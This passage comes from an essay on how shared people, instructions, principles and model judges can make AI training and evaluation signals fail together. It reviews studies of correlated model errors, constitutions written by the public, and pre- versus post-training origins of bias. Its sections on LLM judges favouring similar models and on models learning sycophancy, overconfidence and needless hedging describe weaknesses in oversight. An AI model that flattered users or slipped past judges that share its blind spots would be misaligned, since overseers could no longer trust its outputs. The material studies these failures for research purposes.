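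A developer that uses another company's model as a judge to get an independent assessment may therefore get one influenced by some of the same people. How much this matters depends on what those people brought with them. Someone who has seen a training signal go wrong may be the best person to prevent the same problem in the next one.

### What instructions pass on

Most raters and red-teamers never meet the people who write their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) showed how much instruction writers can still influence workers. It examined 14 datasets of questions for testing whether computer programs understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions that contained a few examples.

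For each dataset, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often the crowdworkers' questions followed it. On average, 73% of the examples and about 60% of the collected questions followed the pattern. In one set of questions about the duration of events, every example contained "how long", and so did 88% of the crowdworkers' questions, although the crowdworkers could also have written "What is the duration of...?"

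To check whether people ask "how long" simply because it is the obvious wording, the researchers compared questions that crowdworkers wrote with and without examples for two of the datasets. The main pattern was substantially less common when the crowdworkers had no examples to copy.

The crowdworkers wrote the test questions under the same instructions as the training questions, so the pattern appeared in both. This can make a model look better than it is. On a dataset of numerical questions, a model trained only on questions with the usual pattern scored 75.7 on test questions of the same form but 31.8 on the rest. More than 60% of the test questions followed the pattern, so the overall score would have hidden much of the weakness. When the researchers trained the model on the full dataset, which included other wordings, the gap disappeared.

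This is a small, measurable case of one document affecting both training and testing. Parmar and colleagues recommend an easy remedy, which is to give each crowdworker a different random selection from a varied pool of examples. However, their evidence concerns wording, and their crowdworkers wrote questions instead of judging answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of research on training with human feedback, cites their work when warning that poor instructions can introduce systematic bias into ratings. That inference is reasonable, although people copy a habit of phrasing much more easily than a moral view.

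InstructGPT is a possible example from ratings. The researchers told contractors to reward epistemic humility, or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. When the finished model was asked what would happen if you fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a discussion of the cannonball's density and the pumpkin's material.

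Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction led contractors to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, one instruction from a few researchers outweighed the dislike of hedging that other researchers have found in human preference data. The researchers may also have learned from this. Askell worked on the paper, and the constitution she later led work on rejects "hedge-everything" help.

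An instruction can also contain a value assumption that nobody notices. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI asked contractors which answer they would prefer from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". A separate checklist included an item on whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Both criteria apply customer-service standards, which suit a refund request but are a doubtful guide to what a grieving person needs to hear or how firmly a model should contradict a user about politics.

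The same instructions show that authors can correct a bias they know about. The instructions told contractors not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the president of the United States.

### What the principles leave undecided

No set of instructions covers every case, so the people and models that apply them must use their own judgment. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this "alignment discretion" and compare it with a judge's freedom to interpret the law. They measured it in two public datasets of human ratings, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

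The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project on writing constitutions with public input. For each pair of answers, they asked the language model GPT-4o which answer better fitted each principle, and allowed it to say neither. They then sorted the pairs:

- If at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, the principles agreed and left nothing to decide.
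- If some principles favoured one answer and some the other, the rater had to choose between principles.
- If no principle favoured either answer, the rater had no guidance.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. Where they agreed on an answer, the human raters chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The researchers selected the principles after the raters had finished, so the raters were not disobeying them. Some of the disagreement may also come from mistakes by GPT-4o. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the agreed answer less than 1% of the time, but this is expected because the test compared the model with its own judgments.

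Agreement between principles does not guarantee a good answer. In the paper's example, the principles all favour "911" over advice to call the emergency number, but a user in Berlin would need to dial 112. Every principle can favour the same wrong answer if the person or model applying them assumes that the user is American.

The researchers ranked the principles by how often raters sided with each one in a conflict, much as chess ratings rank players by wins and losses. The HH-RLHF raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, partly because this section of the dataset was about avoiding harm. Still, nobody had written down how much free speech should count against the other principles. The raters decided that through thousands of separate choices,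 and a model trained on their ratings could learn the result.

Buyl and colleagues tested whether models learn this unwritten order by comparing the raters' ranking of principles with several models' rankings. They measured the share of pairs of principles that two rankings place in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, and unrelated ones would average 50%. The reward models they trained on the human ratings scored between 14% and 21%, so these models had learned much of the raters' order.

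The language models that the researchers then trained with these reward models followed the raters much less closely. On HH-RLHF, the score was 71% for a version of Llama-3 and 44% for a version of Mistral, no better than before the training. Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may fail to transfer human discretion to the main model. Their test does not quite establish that, because it asked the models to choose between two existing answers, whereas the training had taught them to write answers. A model may learn to follow the raters' priorities when it writes without applying them when it judges.

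GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which come from three different companies, generally ranked the principles in similar ways. On HH-RLHF, all three tended to place supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top, and their rankings differed from the human one by 35% to 53%. If a developer used one of these models to apply its constitution, the model's priorities could fill gaps in the text, and switching to another company's model might change little. However, GPT-4o decided what every principle required in every case, and another judge might have found less similarity.

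Anthropic's first constitution gave the model this sort of freedom. In a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, the company explained that the model used one principle at a time to compare answers and saw each principle many times during training. If each principle was equally likely to be drawn, a subject's weight would have depended partly on how many principles covered it. Five principles about offensive language and one about overconfidence would produce five times as many comparisons about offensive language, whether or not Anthropic thought it five times as important.

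### Decisions that stay with the developer

Raters and red-teamers judge one case at a time, but the developer's staff decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors marked whether an output was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped this question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions that contractors could answer more reliably, for example about sexual content, violence, harmful advice and the denigration of protected groups. But contractors no longer had an obvious place to record a problem that was not on the list, such as a model encouraging a lonely user to depend on it.

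Ganguli and colleagues made a similar choice. They tried asking red-teamers how harmful the replies were and how easily someone could act on them, but saw no clear signal in the results and did not report them. *RLHF Deciphered* describes another common filter, keeping only the raters who agree closely with experts. Each of these decisions can be sensible, but colleagues who share an outlook may lean the same way in all of them without planning to.

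As an example of developer culture in practice, suppose that a red-teamer in Jakarta reports that a model told a young woman to ignore her parents' wishes about marriage. A staff member decides that the model was right to support her independence and closes the report. As a result, nobody writes a corrected answer for the training data, and a colleague drafting the release test doesn't find the case in the list of known failures. The red-teamer comes from outside the company's culture and notices something its staff might have missed, but the staff still decide whether it counts as a failure. Whether they are wrong is a dispute about values, and the report is closed without that dispute taking place.

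A published constitution makes some of these decisions visible, but through it a few authors can also affect stages of the work that they take no direct part in. In a 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell discussed how Anthropic uses its constitution in both supervised learning, where a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses its Model Spec in both training and testing.

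Developers have been fairly frank about their limits. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that OpenAI's researchers, contractors or customers were the right people to decide how a model should behave. Anthropic admits in Claude's constitution that its commercial incentive might affect the traits it encourages, and that it works under competition, limited time and immature science. It also expects that parts of its thinking may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". These admissions make it easier to argue for changes, but they do not identify which parts are wrong, because developers cannot point out errors they do not see.

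In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model on any change to the constitution, and to announce publicly if it overrules either of them. This would make it harder for the company to weaken the document quietly. It would do less to uncover a mistake that Askell and Claude share, because Askell wrote most of the text and Claude learned from it.

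### Suppliers that work for several companies

Companies can also depend on the same outside suppliers. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited through Upwork. However, Upwork provided only 17 of Anthropic's 324 red-teamers, and there is no evidence that anyone worked for both companies.

More recently, in 2026, Meta and Google both reported incidents in tests they had run with the same contractor, Irregular. When two companies rely on one tester, a weakness in its methods can affect both of them, and two reassuring results from it are weaker evidence than two from unconnected testers. But sharing a supplier does not show that people at Meta, Google and Irregular hold the same views about how a model should behave.

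### Why overlap does not prove a shared error

The documents show that one group of contractors wrote, ranked and evaluated InstructGPT's answers, that Anthropic's red-teamers also supplied its harmlessness ratings, and that a few researchers worked on several signals. These arrangements could have let a blind spot spread, but none of the documents traces a particular mistake through the ratings, the attack prompts and the principles.

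Whether two groups share members does not reliably show how much their judgments overlap. InstructGPT's unscreened contractors made much the same choices as the contractors its researchers had selected. Judgments can also differ within a single dataset when the question changes. PKU-SafeRLHF contains separate human ratings for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. Buyl and colleagues compared the priorities behind these ratings and found that, relative to the overall ratings, 26% of the pairs of principles were in a different order for helpfulness and 32% for safety. Two groups with no members in common may therefore miss the same thing, and a developer may get signals that check each other from a single group by asking it sufficiently different questions.

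## Shared errors in finished models and their possible sources

Staff lists and rater instructions show where a shared error could enter training, but only tests of the finished model can show whether the model learned it. If shared judgment matters, different signals should fail to catch the same error in a single model. For instance, if a model gives overconfident diagnoses, the reward model should score them highly, the red-teamers should overlook them, and the model should pass a release test based on the constitution. Models from developers with similar staff should also share some errors.

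None of the studies below follows one gap through every signal in this way, and none records who worked for the developers. Most test whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. The models do so more often than chance would predict, but the companies have much more in common than similar staff, so the shared mistakes may have other causes.

### Wrong answers in common

Two good models agree on most questions because they are both right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that both models got wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On the leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Stanford's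 Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors. People who write multiple-choice questions often include tempting wrong answers, so two students who had never met might well pick the same one. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case two models that give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. This would happen most often with accurate models, and Kim and colleagues did find that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong.

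Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but the difference was fairly small, at about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2 on Helm. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies already gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Most of this agreement therefore comes from causes that affect the whole industry. However, these tests are a poor measure of how staff judgment affects models, because they mostly cover academic subjects, where a rater's taste in prose matters little.

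Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that also takes account of how accurate and how confident the models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If expected agreement is 60% and observed agreement is 80%, the models' similarity is 0.5.

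Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of about the same accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions accounted for little of this trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests. This suggests that post-training (everything a developer does after pretraining) adds to the similarity.

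### Model judges that approve their own mistakes

Shared mistakes matter for AI feedback because a judge may approve an error that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models were also more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

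Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the figure for a panel of ten at 3.51. These figures correspond to average error correlations of about 0.39 and 0.21 under the formula for effective sample size given earlier.

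Choosing less closely related judges reduces shared errors only somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Some of the remaining correlation may come from wrong reference labels, since a wrong label makes every judge that answers correctly appear to err.

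### The same answer to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested models on requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They studied more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25, which answered each of 100 requests 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

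Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas. Using answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had studied, they measured pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, near the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues had reported. But the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained.

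The original models used a river in 90% of their metaphors for time, and 15 more recent models did so in 81%. Writers have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may reflect a human habit. Testing this requires human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

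A shared favourite metaphor shows that models trained by different companies can end up with the same default, although such a default is not an error. The models can also produce alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less obvious metaphors across twelve topics. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, while the share they could not classify roughly doubled. This looks more like a learned preference than a gap in knowledge, though either stage of training could have produced it.

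Reward models may add to the uniformity. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Scores from reward models and model judges correlated less with the average human rating when people thought the answers were about equally good. Part of that drop would occur with any measure, because small differences are hard to track. But if a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers much higher, training on its scores will push the main model toward that answer even though the raters had no common preference.

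### Whose judgments the models match

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, recounts two early findings about whose views models reflect. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions language models expressed were skewed ideologically and demographically. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF often answered survey questions differently from people.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared models with individual annotators, the people who label texts for a dataset. They used four datasets:

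- 627 tweets rated for hate speech
- 2,094 YouTube comments rated for acceptability
- 39,461 tweets rated for violence
- 4,554 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and a collection called Civil Comments, rated for offensiveness.

Two small Llama models and two small Qwen models rated the same material.

The researchers measured mismatch with a method based on conformal prediction, a way of estimating how uncertain a model is by checking its predictions against examples set aside for the purpose. Suppose that there are k possible labels, that a person chose label y, and that the model gives y a probability of p_y. The mismatch, called the non-conformity score, is

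(1/k) × [(1 − p_y)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the other labels].

With five labels, a model that gives the person's label 90% and one other label 10% scores 0.004. If it gives the person's label 10% and one other label 90%, it scores 0.324. If it spreads that 90% evenly over the other four labels, it scores 0.203, so the measure penalises confident disagreement more than uncertain disagreement.

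Lai and colleagues then identified each model's "ghost predictions", the labels it gave a text that no annotator had given. The larger models were more confident in these than the smaller ones. A model's "ghost annotator" consists of the three quartiles of its mismatch scores on ghost predictions, and the quartiles of a person's mismatch scores give a comparable profile. The researchers compared these profiles and calculated what share of each demographic group was among the quarter of annotators closest to the model. If group membership made no difference, each share would be about 25%.

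Only the offensiveness dataset had a balanced range of annotators, so all the groups came from it. The four models gave almost the same results when the researchers built a model's profile from any of the other three datasets. Of the ten groups, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest share, at 21.3% to 21.8%, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest, at 28.4% to 29.1%. The young African men were the largest group in the pool, with 169 members, so a small sample does not explain their low share. Lai and colleagues suspect that the cause arises before fine-tuning, from pretraining text that underrepresents sub-Saharan views of what is offensive.

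The consistent results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A share of 21.5% is about 36 of the 169 men, compared with an expected 42. A shortfall of six could easily arise by chance, especially since this group was the lowest of ten. The repeated results are not independent confirmations either, because they all concern the same people. When the researchers built the profiles from the offensiveness dataset, which these men had rated, the men's share varied from 13.0% to 27.2% across the four models.

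The calculation may also have made the models look alike. One of the published shares is 21.45%, which does not correspond to a whole number of people out of 169 but does match 145 out of 676, or four times 169. The shares for the other groups fit the same pattern. This suggests the researchers pooled each person's profiles under all four models, so every model had the same comparison group. The measure is also indirect because it compares the shapes of two sets of mismatch scores, so doubling all three of a person's quartiles would not change the similarity.

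The study therefore gives reason to suspect a shared gap but does not establish one. It also cannot show where such a gap began, because all four models had already been through post-training.

### An audit of model annotators

Kotte tested whether models favour labels that seem socially acceptable over labels that fit the text. Three 7-billion-parameter models labelled tweets for six tasks, under four versions of the instructions. On two tasks, the models erred in opposite directions. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and flagged 3% of the inoffensive ones. Mistral missed 5% of the hateful tweets but labelled 60% of the harmless ones as hate speech, and Qwen's results were similar.

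On abortion, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen all underestimated opposition. Human annotators had labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets as opposed to abortion. Under the basic instructions, Zephyr labelled 27.9% as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. The models labelled many of the tweets neutral instead, although their task was to report what someone else thought. Developers may have good reasons to keep a chatbot from taking sides on abortion, and a preference for neutrality could have affected how the models read other people's views, but Kotte's audit did not test this.

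If models like these supplied AI feedback, their errors would enter the training signal. A developer that used Mistral to enforce a rule against hateful content might train its own model to avoid much harmless speech, while one that used Zephyr would let many insults through. A developer could discover these errors by comparing the two judges, because they disagree.

Comparing judges would help much less with the abortion tweets. The three models together gave about 116 "opposed" labels per 100 tweets, and a majority requires two, so a majority vote could label at most 58% of the tweets as opposed.

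Rewording the instructions didn't reliably help. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure for opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, while asking it to reason before answering raised the figure to 53.9%. A test that checks only totals can also miss serious errors. Zephyr labelled 43% of one set of tweets as hate speech, the same share as humans did, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others.

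Kotte treats the human labels as correct, although they are themselves human judgments. The three models also differ in several aspects of their training, so the audit cannot show which difference caused which error.

### Four possible sources

Developers collect much of the same text from the web, may train their models on each other's outputs, and use the same standard tests (benchmarks) to compare models. Each of these could make models err alike, and so could similar human judgment in post-training, but each would produce a different pattern of errors.

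| Possible source | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Common pretraining text | The gap exists before post-training. Models with different pretraining keep different gaps even if they learn from the same ratings. |
| Models trained on one another's outputs | Similarity follows who learned from whom, and includes accidental quirks and exact phrases. |
| Common benchmarks | Similarity is greatest on tests that all developers use and weaker on new tasks. |
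| Shared human judgment in post-training | The gap appears or grows in post-training, and changes if different people supply the judgments. |

The sources can also combine. Pretraining may give a model a tendency that raters then reward, and a model that learns from another company's model may pick up the preferences of that company's raters.

The leaderboard comparisons, the tweet audit, and the studies of judge panels, time metaphors and ghost annotators mainly compare finished models with one another or with people, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Neither can the repeat of the 1986 experiment, in which coding agents failed on the same inputs. A few details do favour one explanation over another.

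Kim and colleagues found two models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Similar raters could hardly produce such a close match. A common origin could, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. The identical phrases about phone cases may also come from copying, or from advertisements in both models' training data. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit the effect of copying, but companies can also copy from their competitors' models.

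Common benchmarks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also devised their own task, in which 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Models from different companies still deviated from human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65. That figure may be too high, because if the researchers misjudged a candidate, every accurate model would appear to make the same error.

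### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its post-trained version can show when a gap appeared.

Confident errors seem to come largely from post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested models from five families on 22,267 factual questions. The base models made only 38 to 104 confident errors each, because they usually gave low probabilities to answers they did not know. After post-training, confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common, reaching 2,061 in one Qwen model. This fits the earlier example of the rattling car, in which raters rewarded a diagnosis for sounding certain. But a model could also become overconfident without any influence from raters, by imitating demonstrations that always give an answer or by training on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

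Sycophancy appears to start before post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in Llama-3.1-8B. Some heads already carried a stated opinion into the model's answer in the base model. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early heads of this kind, from 0.051 to 0.116, and left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. Raters who like agreement may therefore strengthen a tendency that the model learned from ordinary human writing, though again the comparison does not isolate the raters' effect.

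Post-training also seems to narrow the range of a model's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could choose among options with specified probabilities. Base models were already unreliable. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, instruction tuning increased the average error by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. In another family, OLMo-2, the error grew at every stage of post-training. Additional training on text without instructions did not have this effect.

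Mistral showed this kind of narrowing even though, according to public descriptions, its developers did not use RLHF. The narrowing can therefore occur without preference ratings, though people may still have influenced it through the examples the model imitated.

Other evidence points to pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favoured different values, and traces the differences to the pretrained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling the source and quantity of the data. So the same human ratings can produce different reward models when the base models differ.

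None of the other studies comes as close to finding the same gap in two places. A developer that builds its reward model and its main model on the same pretrained model may give both the same bias, whoever the raters are. But comparing Llama with Gemma can reveal only the values on which they differ. A bias that both models learned from the same web text would cancel out, as a bias common to all raters does.

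*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) appears to support post-training as the source instead. It compares models' preferences among 15 outcomes. Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1-70B come from the same base model, but their preferences correlated at only 0.05. Llama's preferences correlated at between 0.57 and 0.60 with those of DeepSeek, GLM and GPT, which have different base models.

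Much of the contrast may be noise, because Hermes gave a usable answer only 37% of the time and its correlation with other models never exceeded 0.26. The agreement between Llama and the other companies' models does not depend on Hermes, but it could come from similar raters, overlapping pretraining text or copying.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, but among Qwen models the gap grew from one generation to the next. These results count against the idea that post-training simply gives models typical human judgment, since that should make them more like people. Kotte also cites work by Giorgi and colleagues in which models' biases in labelling hate speech differed in structure from those of human annotators.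 Shared human judgment could still have contributed to both findings, because people may reward an assistant for behaviour unlike their own, such as constant agreement.

These comparisons suggest that pretraining supplies some common tendencies and that post-training strengthens some of them and adds others. They don't isolate the effect of the people who supply the judgments, because post-training also changes the examples, the scoring rules and the training procedure. To isolate it, researchers would have to start from one base model, keep the prompts and procedure the same, and change only those people. If one group's ratings produced the gap and another's did not, the difference in judgment would be the likely cause. If both groups' ratings produced it, the gap could still come from a judgment the groups share.

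## Attempts to make the sources of judgment more independent

If one group of people supplies several training signals, a developer can bring in others. Developers and researchers have tried recruiting different people to write principles, rate outputs or serve as outside evaluators. Others have tried to remove a shared bias from the ratings mathematically. Most of these projects changed only one signal, so they show whether different judgments change a model's behaviour but provide much less evidence about whether several signals stop failing together.

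### Separation and forced diversity

*Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* (Strigini, 2007) describes two ways software engineers make programs less likely to fail together. Separation keeps the programming teams apart so that mistakes can't spread from one to another, and forced diversity makes the teams use different designs, tools or methods.

Separating teams helps prevent shared errors that come from links between them, such as common guidelines or an employee who works on two signals. It does little to stop similar people who never meet from making the same errors, as students did in the 1986 experiment. Forced diversity is meant to reduce these errors, and it succeeds to the extent that it lowers the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

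Complete separation is rarely practical. Strigini imagines a team that reports an unclear sentence in the specification and a manager who then sends a correction to every team. The correction removes an error, but it may also pass on the first team's view of the problem, including anything that team overlooked. A developer takes the same risk, usually for good reason, when it adds a red-teamer's complaint to the rater guidelines.

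Strigini advises managers to start from the errors they fear and choose a form of diversity that could plausibly affect them. Running a program on two kinds of hardware guards against hardware faults but not against a misread requirement. Having two models apply the same constitution may expose a quirk in either model, but if a principle in the constitution is mistaken, both will apply it. Adding more kinds of diversity may bring no further benefit, and may force people to use methods they know less well.

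Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, argue for forcing diversity even if it doesn't make the teams' errors any different. Suppose that method A produces a faulty program with probability q_A and method B with a higher probability, q_B, but the manager doesn't know which method is better. If the manager demands one program of each kind, both are faulty with probability q_A·q_B. If each team chooses for itself and picks A with probability α, both are faulty with probability

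[αq_A + (1 − α)q_B]².

If q_A is 2%, q_B is 20% and each team is equally likely to choose either method, the chance that both fail is 0.4% with forced diversity and 1.2% without it. Forcing diversity prevents both teams from picking the worse method. Leaving them free to choose is safer only if α, each team's chance of picking the better method, exceeds 1/(1 + √(q_A/q_B)), which is 76% in this example.

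Popov and colleagues illustrate the argument with C and Pascal programs that people wrote to solve a mathematical problem. Both programs were faulty in 3.9% of randomly chosen pairs and 2.1% of mixed-language pairs. The mixed pairs did better because the Pascal programs were faulty half as often. Different mistakes do not explain the benefit, since faulty programs overlapped somewhat more often in mixed pairs than in random ones. Two Pascal programs would both have been faulty only about 1% of the time, so a manager who knew that Pascal was better here could have used it alone.

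The calculation assumes that one sound program is enough to keep the system safe. That assumption fits a release check that any single evaluator can fail, but it fits training less well, because one correct penalty may not be enough.

Diversity can also be useful when it falls far short of independence. In the 1986 data, pairs with one version from each university failed together about 30 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but only 1/64 as often as the average single version failed.

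### Principles from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-controlled test of changing who writes a model's constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write a constitution and trained a model on it.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the company's tools did not cover it. They also excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

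To choose among these, the researchers used voting patterns to divide the participants into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.475, slightly less than the 0.49 for a statement with 70% support in both. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

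*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't protect a minority scattered across both. That may be acceptable for disputed values, where broad consent matters, but it is a poor way to find blind spots. If one participant in a hundred knows of a danger and the others see no point in mentioning it, a statement about it will fail.

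About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public text put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. It also included a principle that Anthropic's lacked, against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. Having different authors thus added a possible correction for overconfidence, although a model might apply it by saying less instead of expressing doubt.

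Anthropic's judgment still affected the public text. Seven of the 21 example statements the researchers supplied came directly from the company's constitution, though they think this made little difference among 275 statements. They also removed the proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because their model could not do this. An AI agent that can send email could report such activity, and whether it should is a serious question of values.

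The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, using the same helpfulness ratings, harmful prompts and random seeds for both. The models scored almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

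Human ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference in harm. The direction of the harm difference is unclear because the paper calls the same score "harmfulness" in a table and "harmlessness" in the text.

This design isolates the effect of the written principles but leaves other shared influences in place. The public model learned from the same helpfulness raters and harmful prompts as the company's model, and two of the researchers, Deep Ganguli and Liane Lovitt, had also worked on Anthropic's red-teaming study. The researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

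OpenAI involved the public less directly. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

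The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public independently approves of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned from earlier raters.

OpenAI also chose the prompts, and participants could express preferences only among the four answers, though they could add their own scoring criteria. Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The reviewers considered risks that a person ranking single answers might miss, such as large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

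### Reasons as well as choices

Ratings can also mislead because a choice does not reveal the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings. A user complained of having a "flurk" in his "glooben", and both answers asked what he meant. The rater preferred the longer one, explaining in a note that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the problem in English. Without the note, the choice might have suggested a taste for detail.

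Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), an existing method, infers principles from raters' choices alone. Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), also uses the reasons raters gave for their choices and survey answers from the PRISM dataset about how AI should behave in general. A language model rewrites these comments as principles, software groups similar principles, and the model summarises each group. GCAI then keeps the reason-based principles that best predict raters' choices and the survey-based principles from the groups whose members are most alike. In the experiment, each method produced ten principles, and GCAI took five from the raters' reasons and five from the survey answers.

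Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 11.5% of the PRISM survey answers. For words related to safety, the figures were 2.5% and 10.7%. Bell and colleagues explain that raters comment on the answers in front of them, so they have no reason to object to slurs if the model already avoids them. Different people also contributed to the two datasets, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the question and how much from who answered it.

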